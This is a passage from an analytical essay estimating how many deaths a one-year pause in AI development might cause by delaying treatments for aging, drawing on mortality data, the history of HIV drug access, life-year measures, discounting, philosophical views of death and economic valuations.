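The comparison depends on the effect sizes chosen for the three scenarios. Goldman and colleagues based the 25% cut in cancer on recent trends, but nobody had yet slowed human aging. The simulation does show that moderately slowing aging, if someone achieved it, would add more years of life than a large reduction in either cancer or heart disease. *Extending life* (2002) makes the stronger claim that slowing human aging as much as scientists have in rodents would add more healthy years than abolishing cancer, cardiovascular disease and adult-onset diabetes together. But gains in mice have usually been larger than those in longer-lived animals.

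There is some evidence that rapamycin slows aging in many tissues rather than only preventing cancer. About 80% of the mice in the Interventions Testing Program die of tumours, so a drug that prevented only cancer could still lengthen their lives. Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026), in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, describe a study of mouse organs at 22 months, when most of the mice were still alive. Rapamycin had reduced nine of ten kinds of age-related damage, in tissues as different as the heart, liver and tendons, though only five of the reductions were statistically significant. Austad and his colleagues consider the overall evidence inconclusive because many tissues have not yet been tested.

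The preventable share may be lower because nine of the 14 treatments that lengthened life in the same programme did so only in males. When researchers started giving mice the diabetes drug canagliflozin at 16 months of age, males lived longer and females died sooner. If a drug for people worked in only one sex, about half of those who took it would get no benefit.

### An upper bound

Suppose that treatment gave everyone the mortality rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the deaths that remained would be

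8.2 billion × 0.0007 = 5.7 million a year

The treatment would prevent 91% of deaths if everyone received it. There were 62.4 million deaths in 2024, so it would have prevented 56.7 million of them, or 155,000 a day.

The estimate of 155,000 is close to the popular figure of 150,000 because two errors in the popular figure nearly cancel out. People who use that figure start with too few deaths and then assume that medicine could prevent all of them. But the 155,000 estimate assumes a treatment that fully restores youth and reaches everyone on Earth.

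Most of the people saved would also live for a long time. Of the 56.7 million saved in one year, only about 40,000 would die in the next. If doctors instead saved 11 million people from cancer, and those people had the 5% annual mortality rate of an ordinary 80-year-old, about 550,000 of them would die within a year.

Medicine could exceed this bound only by also preventing deaths among healthy young adults, most of which come from outside causes such as accidents. Bostrom calls the 0.07% rate conservative because superintelligence might reduce accidents, infections and suicides too. But the bound is too high for a treatment that acts only on aging, because it counts most child deaths and many young adults' deaths from poverty and infection as preventable. A more realistic figure is about 75%, the share of deaths due to aging calculated earlier with a young-adult death rate of 0.14%.

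### Where 1,400 years comes from

The same mortality rate gives the life expectancy of about 1,400 years that Bostrom uses. Someone with the same chance m of dying every year lives another 1/m years on average, just as it takes an average of six rolls of a die to get a six. With m at 0.0007, that is 1,429 years. Half of all people would die within about 990 years, and a minority would live for several thousand.

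The calculation assumes that the death rate never rises with age, that it applies to people who are already old, and that they can keep getting the treatment they need. It also leaves out new dangers. If wars, pandemics and other disasters added, on average, another 0.07 percentage points to the annual death rate, life expectancy would fall by half, to about 700 years.

Bostrom gives the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries as 0.05% to 0.08%. Raising the rate from the bottom of that range to the top reduces life expectancy from 2,000 years to 1,250, but reduces the number of deaths prevented only from 58.3 million to 55.8 million a year. The choice of rate therefore affects an estimate of deaths much less than an estimate of years of life.

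He also considers a much smaller benefit, in which average remaining life rises from 40 years to 60 because the treatments don't address aging. Even this would be hard to achieve, because under the doubling rule it requires cutting mortality at every age by at least 82%, far more than curing both cancer and heart disease would.

### Deaths that existing medicine could prevent

Inventing a treatment doesn't guarantee that people get it. According to Our World in Data, diarrhoeal diseases still kill about 1,400 young children a day, although the main treatment, oral rehydration, needs only salt, sugar and clean water.

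In *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, Kuruc and Manley use oral rehydration as an example of an idea that everyone can use at once without using it up. That is true of the recipe, but a parent also has to know it, have clean water and recognise when a child needs a clinic. Advanced AI could discover many treatments without giving parents that knowledge or clean water.

Adults miss out on cheap treatment too. The World Health Organization estimates that 1.4 billion people had high blood pressure in 2024 and that just over a fifth of them had it under control, although effective pills have been around for decades. There are large gaps even within the European Union. *The contribution of avoidable mortality to life expectancy differences and lifespan disparities* estimates that if newer member states had the same rates of avoidable death as older ones, men there would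 live four years longer and women 1.7 years longer. About half of that gain would come from fewer deaths from heart disease and stroke. Some of these deaths are avoidable through prevention rather than medical treatment, so better access to doctors wouldn't close the whole gap.

### How HIV drugs reached poor countries

HIV drugs are probably the best precedent for a lifesaving treatment that starts out expensive and that people must take indefinitely. In 1996 doctors in rich countries began combining several drugs that together stop the virus from multiplying. Deaths of Americans with AIDS fell from about 50,000 in 1995 to about 22,000 in 1997, but AIDS deaths worldwide kept rising for another eight years.

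| Year | Access to treatment | AIDS deaths worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Combination therapy begins, at more than $10,000 a year per patient | Rising |
| 2001 | The Indian company Cipla offers a generic combination for $350 a year | Rising |
| 2003 | About 400,000 people in poor and middle-income countries have treatment | Rising |
| 2004 | Large international programmes are starting up | 2.1 million, the peak |
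| 2010 | 7.7 million people worldwide have treatment | 1.4 million |
| 2024 | 31.6 million people have treatment, about 77% of those with HIV | 630,000 |

The death counts from 2004 onwards are from UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV. More than ten million people died of AIDS between 1996 and 2004, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Earlier treatment wouldn't have saved them all, because many were already very ill. Some of the later fall in deaths is also due to fewer new infections. Still, the delay in distributing the drugs led to far more deaths than a one-year delay in inventing them would have.

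Price was only one obstacle. Three years after Cipla's offer, most Africans who needed treatment still couldn't get it, because few governments had the money, clinics or staff. The Global Fund, created in 2002, and the American programme PEPFAR, announced in 2003, paid for much of the expansion. Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president at the time, doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government didn't begin a national treatment programme until 2004. Harvard researchers later estimated that the government's obstruction of treatment had led to more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

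*Mortality transition over a quarter century in rural South Africa* shows what treatment did in one district, Agincourt. Between 2004 and 2007, eliminating HIV and tuberculosis would have added 10 years to a 15-year-old boy's life expectancy there and 14.7 years to a girl's. By 2017–2018, more than 20 years after effective drugs first appeared, it would have added only about three years for either, because most of the possible gain had already happened.

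Coverage can also fall. In January 2025 the US government froze most foreign aid, which interrupted HIV services in many countries. A treatment for aging that people had to keep taking could be interrupted in the same way.

### Weight-loss drugs

GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. They are a useful recent example because they lower the risk of several diseases. In SELECT, a trial of about 17,600 people with heart disease and excess weight, 4.3% of those taking semaglutide died over about three years, compared with 5.2% of those taking a placebo.

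When semaglutide went on sale for weight loss in the United States in 2021, its list price was about $1,350 a month. Researchers have estimated that it costs less than $5 a month to make. Prices have since come down for many buyers, but the World Health Organization expects that by 2030 semaglutide and similar drugs will reach fewer than 10% of the people who could benefit, even if production grows quickly. Semaglutide's patents in India, China and Brazil expire in 2026, about six years before the main American one, so cheap copies may reach some middle-income countries before they reach the United States.

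### Whether AI would widen access

A commenter on Piper's essay in Planned Obsolescence pointed out that existing cures don't reach the poor, and asked why the companies that own advanced AI would behave any differently. The commenter expected AI to be used first to extend the lives of the rich slightly and to give the middle classes bigger houses, and doubted that science could change who holds power.

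Piper's answer, already in her essay, is that she expects economic progress to make medicine affordable for people who can't pay for it today. Another commenter thought AI could also help with delivery, with millions of AI workers planning how to use every factory and truck, training new staff and instructing them as they worked. This would have helped with the HIV drugs, since clinics and trained staff were scarce for years after prices fell, but it wouldn't have helped much against Mbeki's opposition to the drugs.

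How many people could be treated depends heavily on price. Treating all of the roughly two billion people aged 50 or over at $10,000 a year each, the early price of HIV therapy, would cost $20 trillion a year, about twice what the world now spends on health. At Cipla's price of $350 a year, it would cost $700 billion. A pill might well become that cheap, but a gene therapy that doctors have to make and give under close supervision probably wouldn't, unless AI also made manufacturing much cheaper.

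Kuruc and Manley accept that rich people would almost certainly get treatments for aging first, but they don't consider this a good reason to oppose the treatments, since sanitation was unequal too. They argue that aging does the most harm to poor people who depend on manual labour and have no pension, and that gains in health have historically reached the poor faster than gains in income. They also expect insurers and public health systems to subsidise treatment because it would save them the cost of treating the diseases of old age.

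That last argument is weaker than it looks, because Goldman and colleagues found that slower aging would greatly increase US government spending, mainly by extending the time people draw pensions. Raising the eligibility ages for pensions and public health insurance could offset this increase, but voters often resist such changes. If treatment restored people's ability to work, governments would have a much stronger reason to pay for it.

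Recent experience with HIV is more encouraging. Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents infection for six months, reached Eswatini and Zambia in November 2025, five months after American regulators approved it for prevention. The first shipments were small, but donors and generic manufacturers had planned before approval instead of years afterwards. If governments planned for a treatment for aging in the same way, poor countries might wait a few years for it instead of a few decades.

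Eventual coverage of about 80% seems a reasonable central estimate, between the 77% of people with HIV who have treatment and the 85% of infants who get the full course of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Reaching that level could take decades, but slow uptake need not change the number of deaths due to a delay if the delay moves everyone's treatment back equally. Coverage could also stall. High-income countries have about a fifth of the world's deaths, so if treatment never spread beyond them, it would save relatively few people even if 90% of deaths there were preventable.

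| Scenario | Preventable share | Coverage | Deaths prevented a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a healthy 20-year-old's mortality | 91% | 100% | 155,000 |
| Aging reversed, wide access | 75% | 80% | 103,000 |
| Aging reversed, rich countries only | 90% | 21% | 32,000 |
| Aging reversed, access as poor as for blood pressure control | 75% | 23% | 29,000 |

These figures use the number of deaths in 2024. For the same preventable share, wide access would prevent about three and a half times as many deaths as the poor access seen with blood pressure control. The estimates therefore depend much more on how wide access is than on whether the preventable share is 75% or 91%.

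## Counting deaths or counting life-years

Anyone a treatment saves will still die eventually, so preventing a death means postponing it. Counting life-years includes the length of that postponement, which a count of deaths leaves out. The choice of measure affects how large the loss from an AI pause appears and who seems to lose the most.

### Years of life lost in 2023

The usual measure in public health is years of life lost. For each death, researchers look up the remaining life expectancy at that age in a standard life table, then add up the results. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* bases its standard table on the lowest death rate found in any country at each age. A newborn's death therefore counts as about 90 lost years, wherever it happens.

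By this measure the world lost 1.81 billion years of life in 2023 from about 60 million deaths, or 30 years per death.

| Cause | Deaths in 2023 | Years of life lost | Years lost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 60.0 million | 1,809 million | 30 |
| Infectious, maternal, newborn and nutritional causes | 10.3 million | 553 million | 54 |
| Everything else | 49.7 million | 1,256 million | 25 |
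| Newborn disorders | 1.6 million | 146 million | 90 |
| Malaria | 0.7 million | 49 million | 73 |
| Cancers and other tumours | 10.6 million | 267 million | 25 |
| Stroke | 6.8 million | 140 million | 21 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 8.9 million | 183 million | 20 |

Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, kills more than five times as many people as newborn disorders do. But it causes only about 25% more lost years of life. Newborn disorders and malaria together cause more lost years than ischaemic heart disease, though they cause only about a quarter as many deaths.

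Counting life-years instead of deaths gives more weight to deaths that existing medicine could often prevent, and less to the diseases of old age that advanced AI is supposed to cure. Infectious, maternal, newborn and nutritional causes account for 17% of deaths but 31% of lost years. If the goal is to save as many years as possible, there is a strong case for spending more on vaccines and newborn care now, whatever happens to AI.

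Years of life lost show how early people die better than they predict how much life a particular cure would add. In the United States, a cure for cancer would add about 13 years to the life of each person who would otherwise have died of it, while the standard table implies 25 years for the average cancer death worldwide. Part of the gap arises because people in poorer countries tend to die of cancer younger. The rest arises because the table uses the lowest death rates in the world for a person saved from cancer.

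### Curing one disease or reversing aging

*The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) uses a formula for American death rates that gives an 85-year-old a remaining life expectancy of about six years. If doctors cure an 85-year-old's cancer, the patient gains about six years, or fewer if they have other serious illnesses. If doctors instead reverse the patient's aging and keep it reversed, so that the patient's risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the patient gains about 1,400 years. Each treatment prevents one death, but the second adds about 230 times as many years.

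A standard life table doesn't capture this difference, because it counts a death at 85 as the same few years lost whichever treatment would have prevented it. It gives a reasonable estimate of the life-years lost by delaying a cancer drug, but it would greatly understate those lost by delaying a treatment that makes people young again.

After such a treatment, an 85-year-old and a 20-year-old would both have about 1,400 years left on average. If every year counts the same, each death would be about the same loss, so counting deaths would again be a good approximation.

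The number of deaths prevented can be very misleading for weaker treatments. Postponing 50 million deaths by three years adds 150 million years of life. Reversing aging in the same 50 million people adds 70 billion, nearly 500 times as many.

### Discounting a 1,400-year life

Most of a 1,400-year life is so far in the future that many people would give it less weight. Economists do this with a discount rate, which lowers the value of a year of life by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. At 3%, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year now.

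If a person has the same chance m of dying every year and the discount rate is r, their remaining life is worth

1 / (m + r) years

Mortality and discounting enter the formula in the same way because each removes a fixed share of the remaining value every year. With m at 1/1,400, the result is about 33 years at a 3% discount rate and 64 years at 1.5%.

| Person saved | Years gained | Value at 1.5% | Value at 3% |
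|---|---|---|---|
| 85-year-old cured of one disease | 6 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Newborn who then lives to 90 | 90 | 49 | 31 |
| Anyone whose aging doctors reverse | 1,400 | 64 | 33 |

At a 3% discount rate, saving a newborn who then lives an ordinary long life is worth almost as much as giving someone 1,400 years. For the 85-year-old, reversing aging is worth about six times as much as curing one disease, compared with 230 times without discounting. Discounting greatly reduces the estimated loss from delaying a treatment for aging, but it barely affects the loss from delaying one that adds a few years.

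Whether to discount at all is disputable. In his models of when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom accounts separately for the chance of dying before a benefit arrives, so that chance can't also justify the discount rate. The remaining justification is pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it comes later. People clearly have such preferences, but these are a poor guide to the right rate. Bostrom gives the example of someone who resolves to swim and then balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain this. A year of good health in 2226 will be no less enjoyable than one today, but at a 3% annual discount rate it counts for about 0.25% as much.

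Refusing to discount leads to strange conclusions too. The 2021 forum post *How much should we value life?* supposes that a person has a 10% chance of living for 100,000 years, which makes their life expectancy about 10,000 years. For someone with 50 years left, the risk of dying in a car costs the equivalent of about $250 a year. Under the post's assumption, it would cost about $25,000 a year, and the post concludes that driving is probably not worth it. At a 3% discount rate the problem disappears, because even a guaranteed 10,000 years counts as only 33, compared with 26 for a guaranteed 50 years.

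Extra years may also be worth less to people who already have many. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them at once. To model this, he uses a figure from health economics that makes the value of T years proportional to T^0.74. Under this formula, 1,400 years are worth 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times, and a person should take the coin flip only if heads multiplies their remaining life by more than about 2.6. The formula reduces the value of a very long life much less than a 3% discount rate does, which makes 1,400 years worth less than twice as much as 40.

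### What makes a death bad

In his 1970 essay *Death*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that death is bad for the person who dies because it takes away the good things that more life would have contained. Counting life-years fits this view. Nagel compared the poet John Keats, who died in his twenties, with Leo Tolstoy, who died at 82. Keats lost more, but Nagel did not conclude that Tolstoy's loss was insignificant.

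On this view, how bad a death is depends on what would have happened otherwise. An 85-year-old who dies today usually loses a few years of declining health. If a pause delays a treatment that reverses aging, an 85-year-old who dies during the delay loses centuries of good health. On Nagel's view, delaying such a treatment is therefore far worse than it would seem from counting deaths, while delaying a drug that adds a few months is much less serious.

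In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan argues that the badness of a death also depends on how strongly memories, plans and lasting character traits connect the person to the future self who would have lived the lost years. A newborn has almost no such connections, so McMahan considers death less bad for a newborn than for a 20-year-old, even though the newborn loses more years. Anyone who accepts this would count each death from a newborn disorder as much less than 90 life-years.

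McMahan's view also reduces the value of a very long life. A 30-year-old may have only weak ties to the person they would be at 900, who might remember little of their first century and want different things. The effect resembles discounting, but it depends on how much people change instead of how much time passes. An 85-year-old can have strong ties to the person they would be in ten or twenty years, so the view mostly reduces the weight of the later centuries. This lowers the estimated loss from delay, but it is hard to say by how much because nobody knows how much a person would change over 900 years.

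People also disagree about whether creating additional happy people makes the world better. Kuruc and Manley point out that this dispute matters little here, because slowing aging adds years without adding people. For instance, someone who judges the world by average well-being per life may see no benefit in creating more people but would still value longer good lives, because they raise the average.

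They also argue that longer lives should appeal to people who think it especially important to avoid lives that are bad overall. If most experiences are good, a longer life is less likely to be bad on balance, for the same reason that a large sample is more reliable than a small one. The argument holds if the extra years are healthy, but not if a treatment mainly prolongs dementia.

### A normal span of life

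Under the "fair innings" argument, everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan, and people who have already had one should have lower priority for treatment. John Harris discussed this argument in *The Value of Life* (1985), and the economist Alan Williams explored it in a 1997 paper. It gives most weight to the deaths of children and younger adults. Existing medicine could prevent many of those deaths, while treatments for aging would mostly save older people, so delaying treatments for aging counts as less harmful on this view.

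But the normal lifespan can change. Bostrom notes that if people usually lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years. Someone who died at 80 because a pause delayed treatment would then have received less than a fifth of the normal span. The same principle can therefore lower the estimated harm of delay when judged by today's lifespan and raise it when judged by a later, longer one.

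Bostrom also doubts that having lived longer weakens a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. Since both will die at the same age without the drug, it seems implausible to him that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because of having lived fewer years so far.

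He thinks total lifespan is a better measure of how fortunate someone is. He suggests that in rich countries, people around 80 may have the shortest expected total lifespans, because centenarians have already lived longer than most people will and children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. Giving priority to those with the shortest lives would then favour people around 80, who have much to lose from a delay. The pattern is less clear in poor countries because more children die there.

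A more extreme view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", is that life much beyond seventy adds little value for the person living it. Unlike the fair innings argument, which is about who should come first when not everyone can have treatment, this view applies even if nobody else has to give anything up. If it is correct, the main benefit of treating aging would be better health instead of longer life, and delay would do much less harm.

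Bostrom argues that this view confuses age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness, dependence and poor prospects. If an 80-year-old had a young person's health, and their friends and family could also expect to live long, it is hard to see why their years would stop being valuable.

Kuruc and Manley offer a thought experiment that supports him. Suppose humans had evolved to stay healthy until 90 instead of 70. Nobody would take seriously a proposal to make life more meaningful by bringing decline forward 20 years. If a new virus made decline start that early, people would go to enormous lengths to find a cure. This is a good reason to doubt that 70 is special, though it doesn't show that a person's 500th year would be as good as their 50th.

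Bostrom also cites some evidence from old people themselves, in a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over. Researchers asked the patients how much of a year of life they would trade for excellent health. Over two thirds offered a month or less, which means they considered a year in their current state worth at least 11 months of excellent health. People who might have to make decisions for them underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

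The survivors may have been healthier than the patients who died, which could partly explain the later answers. The study also didn't ask anyone to compare a year at 85 with a year at 25. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that life after seventy is worth little to the people living it. These patients were in hospital, where that idea should have been most likely to hold.

### What economists think slower aging is worth

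Economists often estimate the value of longer life from how much money people accept to face a risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 to take a job with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing them, they are in effect valuing a life at $10 million. Kuruc and Manley give $100,000 to $150,000 as a typical American value for one healthy year, which makes 20 such years worth $2 million to $3 million per person.

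*Ten commandments for the future of ageing research in the UK* cites the economists Murphy and Topel, who valued the rise in American life expectancy over the twentieth century at more than $1.2 million per person. For the country as a whole, they valued the gains between 1970 and 2000 at about $3.2 trillion a year.

Scott and colleagues applied the same approach to aging, using an average value of $11.5 million for the life of an adult between 25 and 65. They estimate that slowing aging enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and that adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion. About a fifth of each total goes to people not yet born, so a person-affecting estimate should use $30 trillion and $292 trillion.

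Those are the values of slowing aging permanently, so a one-year delay would lose only a small part of them. Scott and colleagues use a 2% interest rate to convert the $367 trillion into $7.2 trillion a year, about a third of American GDP in 2019. The $7.2 trillion is a rough estimate of what the country would lose if the treatment arrived a year late. Using the full $367 trillion would overstate the loss from a one-year pause about fiftyfold.

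The next table gives their estimates of what a person of each age would pay for one more year of life expectancy. In the first case, people live longer but their health declines as it does now. In the second, slower aging also keeps them healthier.

| Age | Longer life only | Slower aging |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | $97,000 | $179,000 |
| 20 | $142,000 | $263,000 |
| 40 | $199,000 | $334,000 |
| 60 | $258,000 | $379,000 |
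| 80 | $288,000 | $380,000 |

Older people value the extra year more because they would get it sooner and are more likely to live long enough to use it. The figures for years of life lost give more weight to young people because an early death takes away more years. This table is consistent with those figures because it compares gains of one year each.

The estimates also partly answer the full cup view. In the model, a 60-year-old who has already gained many years still values another one, but how much depends on their health. The thirtieth additional year is worth 62% less than the first if health keeps declining on the present schedule, but only 35% less if aging slows.

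But the model may give too much weight to health. It counts an average remaining year at age 80 as worth 57% of a year in full health, whereas more than two thirds of Tsevat's patients valued theirs at 92% or above. If those patients are typical, the model undervalues keeping old people alive in their current health and overvalues making them healthier.

Another estimate, by Goldman and colleagues, is much lower. They simulated older Americans to compare slower aging with cures for single diseases, and valued a 2.2-year gain in life expectancy at $7.1 trillion. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* describes a 270-fold difference between the two studies, but the totals it quotes differ by factors of only about 5 and 52. When Scott and colleagues limited their estimate to people over 50 and adjusted for different discount rates and values of life, they got $21 trillion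 for a two-year gain, about three times Goldman's figure. They attribute the remaining difference to Goldman's assumption that aging would slow gradually instead of all at once.

Kuruc and Manley estimate the cost of delaying a treatment that postpones age-related decline by 20 years. They calculate that getting it one year earlier would be worth $10 trillion to Americans in quality of life. This figure excludes the value of the added years themselves, and most of it comes from higher income. Twenty more working years on top of the usual 40 would increase the workforce by 50%, while the population would grow by 25%. They say this raises income per person by 25%, although 1.5 divided by 1.25 is 1.2, a rise of 20%. They then add another 25% because a larger population produces more ideas and shares fixed costs among more people. Compounding the corrected 20% rise with this 25% still gives their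 total of 50%, or about $10 trillion.

The first gain depends on people retiring about 20 years later, which many would resist. The estimate of the second relies partly on a study of German refugees after the Second World War, which found that places that received more people became richer. That finding may be a poor guide to a world with advanced AI, because if AI systems produce most new ideas, having more people would contribute less to them.

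None of these American figures can be scaled up to the world by population. People with more money will pay more to avoid the same risk, so this method puts a higher value on a year of life in the United States than on one in Nigeria. Counting deaths or life-years avoids that problem.

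## A full estimate for a one-year pause

We can estimate the deaths from a one-year pause by multiplying five numbers:

deaths due to the pause = baseline deaths per year × preventable share × coverage × probability that AI brings the treatments × treatment delay in years

The first three inputs give the number of deaths prevented each year, and multiplying that number by the treatment delay gives the total. The formula includes a probability because a pause would not delay the treatments if advanced AI would never produce them, or if biologists would produce them just as soon without it.

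The speed of research and the length of clinical trials mainly affect when the treatments arrive, and therefore which year's baseline deaths to use, so the estimate doesn't include them as separate factors.

The probability that AI brings the treatments is easy to count twice. The delay in the formula is the delay that occurs if AI does bring them. If there is a 50% chance of that, and the delay would then be six months, the average delay over both possibilities is three months. That average already includes the 50% chance, so multiplying it by 0.5 would wrongly halve the estimate.

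### Three illustrative cases

The inputs below are illustrative. They show what different assumptions imply, and none of the three cases is a forecast.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline deaths per year | 70 million, for arrival around 2030 | 75 million, for arrival around 2035 | 75 million, for arrival around 2035 |
| Preventable share | 0.3, similar to curing heart disease | 0.8, if medicine mostly reverses aging | 0.9, if nearly everyone treated has a healthy 20-year-old's mortality |
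| Coverage | 0.5, halfway between blood pressure control and HIV treatment | 0.7, slightly below HIV treatment | 0.95, above the 85% for a basic infant vaccine |
| Probability that AI brings the treatments | 0.2, if AI probably fails or biologists probably don't need it | 0.5, an even chance | 0.9, if AI is almost certainly necessary and successful |
| Treatment delay | 0.1 years, if rivals continue and biologists use existing AI | 0.5 years, if people make up half the lost time | 1 year, if everyone stops and nobody catches up |
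| **Deaths due to the pause** | **0.2 million** | **10.5 million** | **58 million** |

The plain count for a one-year pause is 62 million, the number of deaths in 2024. The middle case is about a sixth of the plain count, and the low case is about 0.3% of the plain count.

Dividing the high case by 365 gives 158,000 deaths a day, slightly more than the popular figure of 150,000. Using the popular figure therefore requires assumptions roughly as favourable to AI as those in the high case, including wider access than almost any existing medicine has. The middle case gives about 29,000 deaths a day, and the low case fewer than 600.

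The low case uses an early arrival date because most drugs that will reach patients around 2030 are already in trials, so a pause could hardly delay them. A preventable share of 0.3 is generous for such drugs. In the middle case, the input with the least evidence is the 50% chance that AI brings the treatments, because nobody has a record of similar predictions from which to calculate it.

### Choosing the year of arrival

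Baseline deaths for another year equal the projected population multiplied by the projected death rate. The UN expects the death rate to rise from 7.5 per 1,000 people in 2019 to 9.5 in 2050 (reported in Chang, Bolongaita and colleagues, *Epidemiological and demographic trends and projections in global health*, 2025). It also projects a population of 8.5 billion in 2030 and 10 billion by 2061 (reported in Population Matters, *Reproductive rights and the UN’s 2024 population projections*, 2024).

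Linear interpolation between those points gives a death rate of about 8.2 per 1,000 in 2030, or about 70 million deaths. The same method gives 75 million for 2035 and 90 million for 2050. These results agree well with the earlier estimates from births and population growth, but both methods rely on UN projections, so their agreement checks the arithmetic without making the projections more certain.

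If treatments arrive in 2045 instead of 2035, the middle case rises from 10.5 to 11.9 million deaths. If they arrive in 2060, it rises to 14 million. But a later date gives biologists more time to succeed without advanced AI. If that lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.4, the estimate for 2060 falls to 11.2 million, close to the original 10.5 million.

### The middle case in life-years

In 2023, each death took away about 30 years of life on average, by the standard measure. At that rate, the 10.5 million deaths in the middle case amount to 315 million lost life-years. If the treatments cure aging and give people Bostrom's 1,400 years, the loss is 14.7 billion life-years.

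| Type of treatment | Years gained per person saved | Life-years lost | Life-years lost, discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cures | 30 | 315 million | 210 million |
| Cure for aging | 1,400 | 14.7 billion | 340 million |

Without discounting, the loss is about 47 times as large for a cure for aging, but at a 3% discount rate it is less than twice as large. People who agree on all five inputs can therefore still reach very different estimates of the loss.

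The estimate for ordinary cures is probably too high, because cures for separate diseases are unlikely to prevent 80% of deaths. Cancer and heart disease together cause about half of deaths. With a preventable share of 0.5, the middle case falls to 6.6 million deaths, or about 200 million life-years. Each prevented death will also add fewer years of life as people die older. Chang and colleagues report that the median age at death was 76 in 2019 and will be 82 by 2050. Under the rule that mortality doubles every eight years of age, an 82-year-old saved from one disease gains about nine years, compared with 12 for a 76-year-old.

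On the other hand, counting only years of life leaves out illness. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* estimates that illness and disability took away the equivalent of another 990 million healthy years in 2023. If the treatments reduced illness in the same proportion as deaths, the estimate would rise from 315 million years to about 490 million. That is an upper limit, because the main causes of that loss are back pain, depression and anxiety, which a treatment for cancer or even for aging might not cure.

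*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers a rough comparison. It considers whether people would be better off if all of science paused for a year. World life expectancy had been rising by 0.338 years per year, and the paper attributes about 56% of the rise to science. On these figures, a year of science adds about 0.19 years, or ten weeks, to the average life.

Dividing the middle case among 8.2 billion people gives a loss of two weeks each for ordinary cures and about 1.8 years each for a cure for aging. The first figure seems reasonable because delaying some ordinary cures by a few months would lose less than stopping all research for a year. The loss from delaying a cure for aging is much larger than ten weeks because past science added years without curing aging. Most people alive today would gain less than ten weeks from a year of ordinary science,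 since part of the rise in life expectancy comes from fewer child deaths.

### Which input matters most

The next table shows how the estimate changes when one input varies and the others stay at their middle values. The ranges come from the three cases, except that the upper value for baseline deaths is 100 million, the figure for arrival in 2060.

| Input changed | Range | Deaths due to the pause | Highest result divided by lowest |
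|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment delay | 0.1–1 year | 2.1–21 million | 10 |
| Probability that AI brings the treatments | 0.2–0.9 | 4.2–18.9 million | 4.5 |
| Preventable share | 0.3–0.9 | 3.9–11.8 million | 3 |
| Coverage | 0.5–0.95 | 7.5–14.3 million | 1.9 |
| Baseline deaths | 70–100 million | 9.8–14 million | 1.4 |

Treatment delay is by far the most important input, and the one that depends most on how governments and companies design a pause. It is very uncertain even for a specific policy, since Lifland describes the estimated AI delays from a waiting period as medians of wide distributions.

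The order of the inputs in the table depends on the range used for each. Because the formula only multiplies, a 10% error in any input changes the result by 10%, so one input matters more than another only if we are less certain of its value. If coverage could be as low as it is for blood pressure control, about 23%, the lowest result for coverage would be 3.5 million deaths and its ratio would rise from 1.9 to about 4.

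More accurate death counts would barely improve this estimate. *Global age sex specific all cause mortality and life expectancy* estimates that between 59.0 and 61.1 million people died in 2023, and uncertainty of that size changes the middle case by about 0.2 million deaths.

### Inputs that move together

As with preventable share and coverage across countries, multiplying averages gives the wrong answer if the inputs tend to be high or low together.

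The factors in this estimate probably rise together. If AI becomes extremely good at biology, it is more likely to find treatments, and those treatments are likely to prevent more deaths. It may also make them cheaper, which would raise coverage. And if only very advanced AI can produce them, biologists can do less to make up for its absence during a pause, so the treatment delay is longer.

Suppose the low and high cases are equally likely. The expected number of deaths is halfway between 0.2 and 58 million, or about 29 million. Multiplying the average inputs gives

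72.5 million × 0.6 × 0.725 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 9.5 million

This is only a third of the correct answer. Neither of the two possibilities leads to close to 9.5 million deaths, though the result might look reasonable because it is near the middle case.

Inputs can also move in opposite directions. If aging is easy to treat, the preventable share will be high, but biologists are more likely to succeed without AI. Suppose that in this case the preventable share is 0.9 and the probability that treatment depends on AI is 0.3. If aging is hard to treat, suppose the share is 0.3 and the probability is 0.7. If both cases are equally likely, the product of share and probability averages 0.24. Multiplying the average share by the average probability instead gives 0.30, which is 25% too high.

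It is safer to calculate the deaths for each complete case and then average the results. With a 60% chance of the middle case and 20% each for the other two, the expected number is about 18 million. Nearly two thirds of this comes from the high case, so the estimate depends heavily on the probability we give that case. Anyone who quotes an expected number should also give the cases behind it, since none of them has a result close to 18 million.

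### When the result exceeds the plain count

In the high case, the estimate exceeds the plain count of 62 million deaths if treatments arrive after about 2041, because the plain count uses today's number of deaths. If they arrive in 2060, the estimate is 77 million.

The estimate can also exceed the plain count of 62 million if the treatment delay is longer than the pause. The middle case gives 21 million deaths for each year of treatment delay, so a one-year pause would have to delay treatments by about three years to exceed the plain count.

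That could happen if there is a chance that a temporary pause becomes a very long one. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a 50-year pause raises the expected delay to 3.45 years, which gives about 72 million deaths even without allowing for the rise in baseline deaths. If biologists could produce the same treatments after 20 years without advanced AI, the estimate falls to about 41 million.

### Checking a published figure

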